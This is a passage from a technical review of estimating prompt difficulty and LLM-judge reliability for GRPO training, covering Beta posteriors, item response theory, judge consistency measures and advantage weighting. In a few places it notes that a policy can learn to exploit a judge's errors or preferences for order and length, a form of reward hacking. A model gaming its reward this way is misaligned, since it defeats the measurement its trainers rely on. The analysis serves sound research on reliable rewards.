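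This estimator had the lowest error in the comparison, close to the 0.17 between two fresh groups. But its ratios can become extreme, because an answer's probability is a product over hundreds of tokens. DARE limits them to between 1/55 and 55. If one of eight stored answers has a weight of 55 and the others have 1, that answer still has 89% of the total weight.

Reweighting also leaves the estimated success rate at zero if all the stored answers to a prompt failed, even if the policy has since learned to solve it. DARE's published sampling formula then gives the prompt zero probability of being sampled, so no new answers will correct the estimate unless the software sets a minimum probability.

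Better estimates did not clearly produce better policies. When Zhou, Jin and colleagues used each estimate only to select prompts, accuracy on MATH-500 was 69.8% with DARE's estimator, 69.7% with the Beta posterior and 67.4% with random selection. It was also 69.8% with the policy's own difficulty estimates, which systematically overrated the difficulty of easy prompts. With 500 test problems, the standard error of each figure is about two points. Crude estimates may be enough for selection, because any prompt of roughly medium difficulty will do. Weights that multiply the advantages directly may need more accurate estimates.

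### Estimates before the first answer

At the start of training there are no counts to pool. DARE has the policy answer each of 256 reference prompts eight times. It then predicts the difficulty of any other prompt as a weighted average of the reference prompts' difficulties, with more weight on those whose text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) are similar to that prompt's.

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) uses a smaller model to set the starting estimate for each prompt. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers every prompt 16 times, and its success rate φ gives the starting counts of passes, α = 4φ + 0.001, and failures, β = 4(1 − φ) + 0.001. The 16 answers count as only four because they come from a different model. If the small model solves a prompt 12 times out of 16, the counts start at about 3 and 1. If two of the policy's first eight answers then pass, the counts become about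 5 and 7, and the estimated success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.42.

ThinkPrior ranks prompts by the probability that a group contains both passes and fails, averaged over the Beta distribution for the prompt's pass rate. This average depends on how certain the estimated pass rate is, as well as on the estimate itself. With groups of eight, a prompt whose pass rate is known to be 0.5 has a probability of 0.99. A prompt with α = β = 1 also has an estimated rate of 0.5, but its average probability is 0.78 because the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

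The tests used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 250 mathematics problems, with 60 steps of eight prompts each. Over 16 runs per method, setting the starting counts from the small model's results cut the share of unanimous groups in the first ten steps by 55%, compared with giving every prompt the same starting counts. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.5. These results are fairly strong, though indirect, evidence that the prior predicts success rates, but weak evidence that it improves the policy.

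Sha and colleagues also set the starting counts with a two-parameter IRT model fitted to the answers of several models. Over three runs per method, 12.5% of early groups were unanimous with the IRT model, 13.8% with the small model's success rates and 20.4% with identical starting counts. IRT seems to work about as well here as measuring success rates directly, though three runs are too few to show which is better.

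If a small model fails a prompt all 16 times, the expected probability of a mixed group is about 0.1%. The prompt then drops to the bottom of the ranking, even if the larger policy could solve it.

### Reusing the posterior in the advantage

*MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the discounted Beta posterior of MoPPS to compute advantages. In GRPO, a correct answer's advantage depends on how many of the other seven answers in its group happen to be correct. MaPP replaces that advantage with its average over the groups that the posterior makes plausible, leaving out the answer's own verdict so that the answer does not influence its own baseline.

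In the worked update, five of the prompt's eight answers passed, so GRPO gives each pass an advantage of +0.77 and each fail −1.29. The posterior, with counts of 7 and 7, puts the success rate at 0.5, which is in effect equivalent to putting the fifth pass down to chance, so MaPP gives each pass +1.03 and each fail −1.03.

Ren and colleagues prove that this estimate has a lower mean squared error than GRPO's advantage once the prompt's posterior has had a few updates. With the same number of answers, MaPP improved average accuracy by up to 2.45 points over the strongest competing method on mathematics, planning and geometry tasks. That gain supports the posterior only indirectly, because MaPP also changes how the trainer selects prompts. The four papers show that pass counts can rank prompts usefully, but only the DARE comparison quantifies the error in the success rate.

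### Why discrimination is harder

One policy at one moment gives only one point on a prompt's curve, which is not enough to determine the slope. If the policy has ability θ = 0 and solves a prompt 30% of the time, the two-parameter model fits equally well with a = 0.5 and b = 1.69, with a = 1 and b = 0.85, or with a = 2 and b = 0.42. More answers from the same policy would give a more precise estimate of the solve rate but would not distinguish between these fits.

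With two checkpoints, we can estimate the slope from the change in log-odds:

a = (logit p₂ − logit p₁) / (θ₂ − θ₁), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the policy gains one unit of ability between two checkpoints and its success rate on a prompt rises from 0.38 to 0.62, the prompt's discrimination a is 1. With eight answers from each checkpoint, the standard error of a is also about 1. Reducing it to 0.2 takes more than 200 answers per prompt from each checkpoint, or about 800 if the policy gains only half a unit.

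The answers also have to be comparable across checkpoints. If the instructions, sampling temperature, length limit or judge changes between checkpoints, pass rates can shift more on some prompts than on others, and the shift will appear in the fit as a difference in discrimination. The abilities θ₁ and θ₂ must be estimated on a common set of prompts. The success rate on a prompt can rise because the policy became more able overall or because it trained on that prompt, and a selector such as MoPPS chooses some prompts far more often than others. Held-out prompts avoid this problem, but the weights are needed for the prompts used in training.

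Using many different models as respondents avoids the practice effect, but the discrimination estimates are unstable even with a large collection. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. To test stability, they split the language models into two random halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests.

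This happens because some items separate a small set of models perfectly by chance. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and the estimate of discrimination, a, grows without limit. The estimate of difficulty, b, has a similar problem for items that nearly every model passes or fails. With priors that pull extreme estimates back, retention rose to 68% and 76%.

Those figures are encouraging, with three reservations. Pulling estimates together raises retention whether or not the item ranking improves (if every item had the same a, retention would be 100%), although most estimates hardly moved in this case. The test also covers the sharpest items, while a trainer looking for bad grading cares about the flattest ones. Finally, a training run with ten checkpoints has far fewer respondents than either half of this collection.

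The same study tried models with a lower limit above zero. These improved the fit only on HarmBench, and even there the two-parameter model did better on a stricter criterion. A language model grades HarmBench, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that its leniency on some items acts as a floor on the pass rate. False passes enter the four-parameter curve described earlier in the same way. Adding an upper limit as well made the fitting procedure fail. Estimating t and f from the limits of the curve is therefore unrealistic even with this many models, let alone with a few checkpoints.

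### Predicting discrimination from the text

Having a language model read a prompt and estimate its discrimination would take much less compute. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 793 reading-comprehension questions whose discrimination was known from real students. They asked 42 language models to estimate it, giving each model four versions of the instructions. Among questions for students at the same level, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual discrimination was 0.012, and the best of the 168 combinations of model and instructions reached 0.172. Showing three of the models worked examples helped them predict values in the usual range but did not improve their ranking of the questions.

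The researchers then had the models answer the questions and computed discrimination from which models got which questions right. The correlation rose to 0.231, which they consider too weak for calibrating a test. Most of that signal came from differences between models. Telling a model to answer as a weak, average or strong student did not reliably produce respondents of different ability. Prompting a single policy to imitate different ability levels therefore probably cannot replace missing checkpoints.

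This study predicted discrimination among human students. Questions might separate language models for other reasons, so their text could predict discrimination among policies better than these results suggest. But the results don't support using such predictions as weights.

### Low discrimination as a sign of bad grading

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct reason to connect the two. They fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models and report that many items with low discrimination have wrong answer keys.

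Their test, however, counted labelling errors among the items their method selects. It picks the most informative items for each model, which favours high discrimination and a difficulty close to the model's ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, sets of 100 items chosen this way contained 0.01 known labelling errors on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets. This is good evidence that highly discriminating items rarely have wrong keys, but it does not show how many low-discrimination items do.

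Most items with low discrimination may still have correct keys. Suppose 0.75% of all items have wrong keys and every one of them falls in the tenth of items with the lowest discrimination. Then 7.5% of that tenth have wrong keys, and a trainer who gave the whole tenth less weight would penalize about twelve sound items for each bad one. With a model judge that errs more often than an answer key, fewer sound items would be penalized for each bad one, but a curve can be flat for many other reasons.

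| Cause of low fitted discrimination | Observed pass rate as ability rises | Are the grades wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge barely responds to correctness | Nearly flat between f and t | Yes |
| Wrong reference answer | Falls, or stays low | Yes |
| Obscure fact that reasoning does not supply | Nearly flat | No |
| Prompt needs a different skill from the rest | Rises for some models only | No |
| Ambiguous wording | Levels off below 1 | Sometimes |
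| Answer is easy to guess | Starts well above 0, so rises less | No |
| Too hard or too easy for every model in the fit | Flat near 0 or 1 | No |

A judge with J = 0.5 halves the slope at the middle of the curve. This is hard to notice because discrimination varies widely between prompts anyway, by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study. A falling curve is much more distinctive, and it was the most accurate sign of a wrong answer key in Land and Bikel's audit.

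### Circularity when the judge supplies the verdicts

MoPPS, DARE and ThinkPrior were tested on mathematics problems graded by programs with access to the correct answers, so the pass counts were close to counts of correct answers. With a model judge, the same updates estimate the observed pass rate m instead of the true success rate p. The difference is greatest for prompts that the policy cannot solve.

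With a perfect judge, such prompts have no passes. An IRT fit places them at the top of the difficulty scale, where the model cannot distinguish between them, as Hofmann and colleagues note. False passes lower their estimated difficulty. The table uses the Rasch model with false-pass rates of 0.1 and 0.336, the second from the language-model judge on MATH-500.

| Prompt | True p | Observed m | Fitted b − θ | Chance of a mixed group of eight | m after the policy gains 2 units |
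|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, perfect judge | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 57% | 0.45 |
| Unsolvable, f = 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 57% | 0.10 |
| Unsolvable, f = 0.336 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.7 | 96% | 0.34 |

The first two prompts are indistinguishable today. The third looks only moderately hard, and ThinkPrior's rule would rank it almost as high as the best possible prompt, whose chance of a mixed group is 99%. Collecting more verdicts does not help, because the estimate converges to m. After 800 verdicts on the second prompt, the estimate would be 0.10 with a standard error of 0.01, even though the true rate is zero.

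Methods that reuse this history can carry the error forward. Suppose a prompt has failed so often that its counts are 1 and 17, and the judge then passes one wrong answer in a group of eight. MaPP gives that answer an advantage of +2.32, only slightly below GRPO's +2.65, because it treats a pass after many fails as rare and valuable. On hard prompts, DARE takes a stored answer that passed and turns its main steps into a hint for new attempts. If the judge was wrong to pass that answer, the hint steers new attempts toward the same mistake.

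The last column of the table suggests a way to tell hard prompts from unsolvable ones. As the policy improves, the pass rate rises on the hard prompt but not on the unsolvable ones, so the fitted discrimination of the unsolvable prompts falls. But this difference appears only after the policy has trained on the false passes for a long time, and the pass rate stays just as flat on a solvable prompt about an obscure fact. If f rises during training, the fit gives an unsolvable prompt falling difficulty or healthy discrimination, which makes the prompt look worth keeping.

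Distinguishing unsolvable prompts from rarely solved ones requires an estimate of f from outside the pass counts, such as repeated verdicts combined with reference labels. Even when t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 are known exactly, the pass rate is 0.10 for an unsolvable prompt and 0.14 for one that the policy solves 5% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 225 verdicts on independent answers, or 28 groups of eight. A Beta posterior with λ = 0.5 retains only about two groups' worth of verdicts.

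## Measuring how reliable the judge is on each prompt

With one verdict per answer, a trainer can learn a prompt's observed pass rate m and nothing else. If the verdicts are independent, the number of passes in a group depends only on m, and so does the variance of the rewards, m(1 − m). The relation m = f + J·p is then a single equation with three unknowns: p, t and f. A pass rate of 0.30, for example, fits all four of these cases:

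| Judge | p | t | f | Signal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fairly good | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Never fails a correct answer but is easily fooled | 0.10 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Passes 30% of answers at random | any | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Scores on a scale have the same problem. With one score per answer, we can compute the total variance within a group, but *RAR^2* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards, points out that we can't tell how much of it is noise.

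To learn more about how reliable the judge is on a prompt, a trainer can ask the same judge again, reword its instructions, ask other judges, or compare its verdicts with reference labels. These methods are listed roughly from least to most expensive. The first three measure only consistency, so measuring accuracy requires reference labels.

### Repeating the verdict

Let qᵢ be the probability that the judge passes answer i. Two independent verdicts on that answer are both passes with probability qᵢ². For the fairly good judge in the table, the share of answers that pass twice is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.21. For the random judge it is 0.3² = 0.09, and for a judge that always repeats its verdict it is 0.30. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures where a judge falls between these two extremes:

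ICC = (share passing twice − m²) / (m − m²)

For the fairly good judge, this is (0.21 − 0.09) / (0.30 − 0.09) = 0.57, the same as its signal share. The two are equal because this judge's errors are independent each time it grades an answer. If the easily fooled judge always passes the same 22% of incorrect answers, its repeated verdicts are identical and its ICC is 1, although its signal share is only 0.26. Errors that the judge repeats look like real differences between answers, so the ICC is an upper limit on the signal share.

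A third verdict adds a third equation, since the share of answers that pass three times is p·t³ + (1 − p)·f³. For a judge with t above f, the three equations have a unique solution, but it is right only if all correct answers have the same chance t of passing and all incorrect ones have the same chance f. For the easily fooled judge, the equations give p = 0.30, t = 1 and f = 0, which describes a perfect judge. The equations separate the answers that the judge tends to pass from those it tends to fail, but the verdicts don't show whether the answers it tends to pass are correct.

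With numeric scores, repetition splits the variance in the same way. Suppose a judge scores four answers to one prompt three times each, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5, 5, 8 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |

The average of the last column, 1.25, is the noise variance of a single score. The four means have a variance of 2.67, but this includes a third of the noise variance, or 0.42. Subtracting that leaves 2.25, the variance due to stable differences between the answers. If the trainer uses one score per answer, the ICC is 2.25 / (2.25 + 1.25) = 0.64. Averaging three scores per answer raises it to 2.25 / 2.67 = 0.84.

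Twelve scores are far too few to make these figures reliable. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval around 0.64 runs from 0.06 to 0.97. With eight answers and the same estimate, it would still run from 0.25 to 0.90. If a trainer weighted each prompt by its own ICC, the weights would therefore partly reflect chance.

### How often judges change their minds

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated verdicts many more times than would be practical in a training run. The study used 29 tasks, each with two good answers, in ten categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times and also scored each answer from 1 to 10, 50 times.

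On average, the judges departed from their most common verdict on a pair in 13.6% of comparisons. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on at least eight of the 29 tasks, but deviated more than 20% of the time on another eight. Coding, writing and reasoning were the least stable categories, although each had too few tasks to establish the differences firmly.

A single comparison matched the majority verdict of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. Reaching 95% took 11 comparisons on average, and for the less stable half of the tasks even 50 were not enough. If verdicts on single answers behaved similarly, a group of eight answers would need 88 judge calls, at 11 per answer, and the result would still be only a good estimate of the judge's own majority verdict.

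Setting the judge's temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its output, takes much less compute. It cut the rate of deviating verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. However, it can turn a random error into a permanent one. If a judge passes an incorrect answer 60% of the time at normal temperature, it may pass that answer every time at temperature 0, making its verdicts more consistent but wrong more often.

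These results come from two judges from one company and from pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. Judges can be more consistent when the questions are narrower. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge checked rubric requirements ten times on each of ten solutions, and its verdicts agreed with each other at a rate of 0.983. The paper treats agreement with human annotators separately.

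### Why variance between questions is the wrong variance

Yagubyan also reports ICCs of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini's scores and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini's. Over both judges, 55.3% of the score variance was between questions and 44.7% was variation in repeated scores. In GRPO, the signal comes from differences between answers to the same question, because subtracting the group's mean removes every difference between questions. The 55.3% therefore doesn't measure how much of a GRPO reward from these judges would be signal.

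Those differences were small in this study. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while the noise variance of a single score was 0.359. Two scores 0.36 apart have a variance of 0.065, so in a group with that gap, stable differences would make up 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.359), or about 15% of the variance. That share would be higher in groups with more varied answers, but we can't tell how much higher from the 55.3%.

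*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found the same pattern when a judge had to pick the best of several answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The judge's scores largely agreed with the reference scores on which prompts had generally good answers, but their correlation was only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 score levels, so 66.5% of answer pairs were tied.

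Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on models that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work, measured the right variance. For a fixed sample of prompts, they score several answers to each prompt several times with identical judge settings. They average the noise variance over all the answers and estimate the variance that a group would have if each answer got a single score. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

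SNR = √(variance within the group / noise variance − 1)

For the four answers in the example above, the SNR is √(3.5 / 1.25 − 1) = 1.34. A judge whose scores are unrelated to the answers has an SNR of 0 on average. An SNR of 1 corresponds to an ICC of 0.5.

The team used this ratio to compare judge models, grading instructions, levels of reasoning effort and numbers of criteria per call. They found that it helped predict whether a reward would rise during training, which makes it useful for screening, but a reward can also rise because the policy has learned to exploit the judge. Chen, Parker and colleagues use the ratio only to reject noisy configurations, and rely on comparisons with domain experts to establish that a reward measures the right thing. They pool the noise over many prompts, so their estimate for each judge configuration is much more stable than one from a single group, but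 it cannot identify the prompts on which that configuration fails.

### Rewording the instructions

A judge may consistently give one verdict under one set of instructions but change it when the instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. Yagubyan tested two wordings on ten of the tasks with two judges, and the majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the majority of 20 votes can easily shift on a close comparison even if the wording stays the same.

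Choi and colleagues ran a fuller test with the graded response model described earlier. They used the original instructions plus three versions with small changes: misspelled words, extra line breaks, or a few synonyms. The model gives each version its own discrimination and thresholds.

They derived two measures of consistency from the fit. The first is based on the spread in estimated quality among answers that received the same score. The coefficient of variation, C_V, is how much this spread varies across the four versions, relative to its average, and they accepted values up to 0.10. The second measure, marginal reliability, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates. They wanted it to be at least 0.70.

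None of the seven judges met both standards on all 20 criteria. GPT-4o did well at judging the relevance of summaries, with a C_V of 0.05 and a reliability of 0.92. Every judge had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a C_V of 1.00 or more on all six image criteria, even though its reliability there was above 0.90.

More detailed instructions usually made judges less sensitive to small changes, but also asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. With both detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's C_V for the naturalness of replies fell from 0.28 to 0.01. For GPT-4o-mini, adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions raised C_V on all five chatbot criteria. A trainer should therefore test the exact judge and instructions they will use for the reward.

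Choi and colleagues compare a judge with people only after finding it consistent. One measure is whether an answer has to be more extreme to get the highest or lowest score from the judge than from people, which was true of nearly all the judges. The other is the Wasserstein distance, or how much the judge's distribution of estimated quality would have to shift to match the human one. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.61.

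Neither is a good guide to the judge's accuracy for GRPO. A judge could rank every answer in the reverse order from people and still have the same distribution of scores and a distance of zero. The correlation between individual scores is more relevant, and for text it was only 0.2 to 0.5. It covers answers to different prompts, so it may overstate how well the judge compares answers within one group.

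### Rewording the answer, and when noise reverses an advantage

Repeating a verdict also misses the judge's reactions to irrelevant features of an answer, because those features are unchanged. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured these reactions in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, using travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They produced 55 versions of each of 60 plans, keeping the itinerary but changing the wording, layout or order. Three judges scored every version from 1 to 10 at temperature 0, and also scored each original plan five times.

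For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers, repeated scores of an unchanged plan had a variance of 0.42, while scores of the reworded versions had a variance of 1.10. Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical plans the same score, so its ICC in a repeat test would be 1. Yet its scores for the reworded versions of these plans had a variance of about 1.6. In one case, changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travellers raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

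Zheng and colleagues then worked out how often such noise gives an answer an advantage of the wrong sign. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as a ratio of variances (the square of the Thomson ratio). If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and an answer's true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean, the probability of the right sign is

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For groups of eight, this gives:

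| Signal variance / noise variance | Probability of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% |

Most answers are less than one standard deviation from the mean, so they get the right sign less often. At a ratio of 1, an answer a quarter of a standard deviation away gets the right sign only 61% of the time, though an error there matters less because the answer is nearly average.

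The paper warns that the table is optimistic, partly because real errors are correlated within a prompt. Whether this correlation matters depends on its kind. An error common to the whole group cancels, but a judge's preference for a certain order or length does not, and the policy can learn to satisfy it.

Averaging repeated scores cannot remove such a preference either. With enough repeats, the average converges on a score that reflects the judge's usual weighting of the travellers' interests, which may not be the intended one. Zheng and colleagues therefore fix each traveller's weight before scoring and have the judge separately rate how well the plan suits each traveller.

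They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on this reward and on three alternatives. Their own reward produced the best plans, scoring 7.07 on a measure of group benefit, up from 6.17 before training. But consistency alone did not predict the results. With eight travellers, scoring by a fixed rubric had about half the presentation variance of a single overall score (0.82 compared with 1.57), yet the policy trained on the rubric scored lower, at 6.31 compared with 6.50. The rubric may have measured general qualities of a plan consistently without measuring each traveller's satisfaction, which would fit the paper's own criticism of it.

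### Asking other judges

A second judge can reveal errors that the first one repeats, if it does not share them. If two judges each pass 20% of incorrect answers and their errors are independent, both will pass an incorrect answer 4% of the time. If they pass the same incorrect answers, that rises to 20%, and comparing their verdicts reveals none of these errors. The three-verdict equations are also easier to justify with three different judges than with three verdicts from one, although models trained on similar data may well have similar weaknesses.

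Judges often disagree. Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same answer on only 22 of 29 tasks (Cohen's kappa 0.51), even though they came from the same company. Disagreement was greater in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of agents that work in continuous time. Quality appeared to improve under one judge, but it fell for all seven models when a judge from another family scored the same transcripts. The two judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.07.

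The researchers could not tell from the disagreement alone which judge was right. They found a likely cause by hiding the agents' visible reasoning from the first judge, which removed most of the gain for six of the seven models. Such a follow-up is hard to do for thousands of prompts.

A larger panel can show where judges as a group are unsure. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* had 17 open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. It fitted a many-facet Rasch model to their ratings and another to the ratings of eight people. Each Rasch model predicts a rating from the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater and the severity of the criterion. The paper defines residual hardness as the average absolute difference between the actual and predicted ratings. If the Rasch model predicts that three judges will each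 give a 4, and they give 4, 4 and 2, the residual hardness is 0.67.

The model judges and the people agreed moderately about quality (correlation 0.37) but hardly at all about which ratings were hard (0.15). Weak judges do not explain this, because with only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while that for hardness was 0.09. With ratings split into easy and hard at the median, the models found factual consistency hard more often than people did (75% of ratings compared with 51%) and coherence hard less often (35% compared with 57%).

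A trainer could give less weight to prompts on which a panel of judges disagrees, but these results suggest that the cases this picks out would differ from those people find difficult. This weighting would also miss mistakes that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a summary on all four criteria, the fitted model gives that summary a higher quality, and the summary's residual hardness can be low. In the same study, predictions of which ratings would be easy for people and hard for models, based on features such as length and the number of digits, were better than chance but weak. They ranked such a case above another one 63% of the time.

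### Comparing with reference labels

A trainer can estimate t and f separately by checking the judge's verdicts directly against reference labels, but this requires many labels.

Suppose an expert labels a whole group of eight answers to a prompt with p = 0.25 and finds two correct and six incorrect. With two correct answers, the estimate of t can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. For a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the standard error of J is about 0.24. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 72 correct and 72 incorrect answers to the same prompt. A policy that solves the prompt 1% of the time would have to generate about 7,200 answers to produce 72 correct ones.

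A trainer can use labels more efficiently by sampling passes and fails separately, because the pass rate m is already known. For the fairly good judge at m = 0.30, an expert would find that 75% of the passing answers and 3.6% of the failing answers are correct. The true success rate is then 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.036 = 0.25. Correct answers that pass make up 22.5% of all answers, so t = 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.9. Incorrect answers that pass make up 7.5%, so f = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.1. On hard prompts, labelling the few passes is especially informative because each one has a large effect on the update.

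In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) train a linear probe to predict whether a judge's verdict is right from a weighted sum of the judge's activations at the last token. The training labels came from a dataset of about 23,000 pairs of answers. Once trained, the probe can assess a new verdict from a single run of the judge, which takes about a tenth of the computation of asking the judge ten times.

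The next table shows the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on three benchmarks. The probe was trained on other examples from the first benchmark, but on none from the other two.

| Source of the confidence estimate | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge states its confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
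| Agreement among ten verdicts | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The second row is direct evidence that consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. The Llama judges agreed with themselves much more often than they were right, while the Qwen judges were right more often than they agreed with themselves. The probe did best on the first two benchmarks, but its estimates were too conservative on RewardBench, where the judges made few mistakes.

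A small gap does not mean the probe can tell good verdicts from bad ones. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a probe that predicts 70% for every verdict would have a gap of zero but be useless for comparing prompts. On JudgeBench, the probes gave a correct verdict higher confidence than an incorrect one with a probability between 0.52 and 0.71 for the seven judges tested, where 0.5 is chance. The probes also learned from comparisons between two answers, so a GRPO trainer whose judge grades answers one at a time would need new labels. The trainer would also need access to the judge's internal states.

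### Pooling error rates across prompts

Since no single prompt gets enough labels, a trainer has to pool labels from similar prompts. The simplest way is to estimate one t and one f for each type of prompt, such as geometry or contract law, or for each band of difficulty. If experts mark 400 answers to geometry problems as incorrect and the judge passed 60 of them, the estimate of f is 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.02. Difficulty bands help when error rates change steeply with difficulty, as with the judge described earlier that rejected about half of the correct answers to its hardest problems.

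Partial pooling combines the band's rate with whatever labels the prompt itself has. Suppose the false positive rates of individual geometry prompts follow a Beta distribution with α₀ = 3 and β₀ = 17, which has a mean of 0.15. If the judge passed s of n labelled incorrect answers to a prompt, the estimate for that prompt is

f = (α₀ + s) / (α₀ + β₀ + n)

With three passes out of six, the prompt's own rate is 0.50 and the pooled estimate is 6 / 26 = 0.23. The band has more weight in the pooled estimate because it counts as 20 labelled answers, while the prompt has only six.

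How much the band should count depends on how similar its prompts are. In Xin's rule-based checkers, errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. A Beta distribution with that correlation and the same mean has α₀ + β₀ = 0.89, so the band counts for less than one labelled answer, and the estimate becomes 0.45. Pooling would then add almost nothing, and the trainer would need narrower bands or many more labels per prompt. Narrower bands may help because Xin's correlation differed widely between answer formats.

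To find out how much the judge's error rate varies between prompts, the trainer needs several labels on each of at least some prompts. Suppose 400 geometry prompts have one labelled incorrect answer each, and the judge passed 60 of those answers. The judge may have a 15% false positive rate on every prompt, or it may pass every incorrect answer on 15% of the prompts and none on the rest. One label per prompt can't distinguish these cases, which is the original identification problem again. Labelling four incorrect answers to each of 100 prompts takes the same number of labels and can distinguish them.

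The bands should not be based on the judge's own pass rates, because an unsolvable prompt on which the judge passes a third of the answers would then be grouped with prompts of moderate difficulty. If that band has t = 0.9 and f = 0.15, the correction (m − f) / J gives an estimated success rate of (0.33 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.24 for a prompt that the policy never solves. Grouping prompts by subject, answer format, or solve rate against a trusted answer key is safer, because a judge error cannot move a prompt from one band to another.

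## Turning the estimates into weights and corrected rewards

A trainer can use estimates of the policy's success rate p on a prompt and of the judge's rates t and f to adjust the advantages. On prompts where the verdicts provide little information about correctness, the trainer can either shrink the advantages or enlarge them to make up for the signal lost to the judge's errors. Researchers have tried both approaches with GRPO, and the two have opposite effects on hard prompts.

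### The least-squares weight

With a perfect judge and no division by the SD, an answer's advantage would be c − p, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The trainer has only the centred verdict, r − m. The least-squares weight is the number w that brings w(r − m) as close as possible to c − p, in the sense of the smallest expected squared gap:

E[(w(r − m) − (c − p))²] = w²·m(1 − m) − 2w·J·p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)

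Here m(1 − m) is the variance of the verdicts and J·p(1 − p) is their covariance with the truth. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = J·p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m))

This has a simple meaning. By Bayes' rule, an answer that passed is correct with probability t·p/m, and one that failed is correct with probability (1 − t)·p/(1 − m). The difference between the two is p(t − m) / (m(1 − m)), and since t − m = J(1 − p), that difference is w. The weight is therefore the chance that a passed answer is correct minus the chance that a failed one is. For a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1:

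| p | Chance a passed answer is correct | Chance a failed answer is correct | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.006 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

Applying the weight is the same as replacing each verdict with the probability that the answer is correct given that verdict, and then subtracting the mean. At p = 0.01, a pass would earn a reward of 0.083 instead of 1.

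*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures both probabilities for several kinds of grader. When a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, it flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones, but nearly all the answers it flagged were wrong. For a checker like this with t = 1 and f = 0.9, on a prompt with p = 0.3, the weight is 0.32, so a pass gets an advantage of +0.02 and a fail gets −0.30. A single weight for the whole group is enough to make a fail count far more than a pass, because subtracting the mean already shrinks the advantage of a verdict that nearly every answer receives.

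For numerical scores of the form r = q + e, the same calculation gives a weight equal to the signal share. For pass/fail verdicts, the signal share is J·w. The weight for numerical scores rises with the judge's discrimination a, because the signal share does. In the earlier example, this weight would be 0.55 for a = 2 and 0.07 for a = 0.5.

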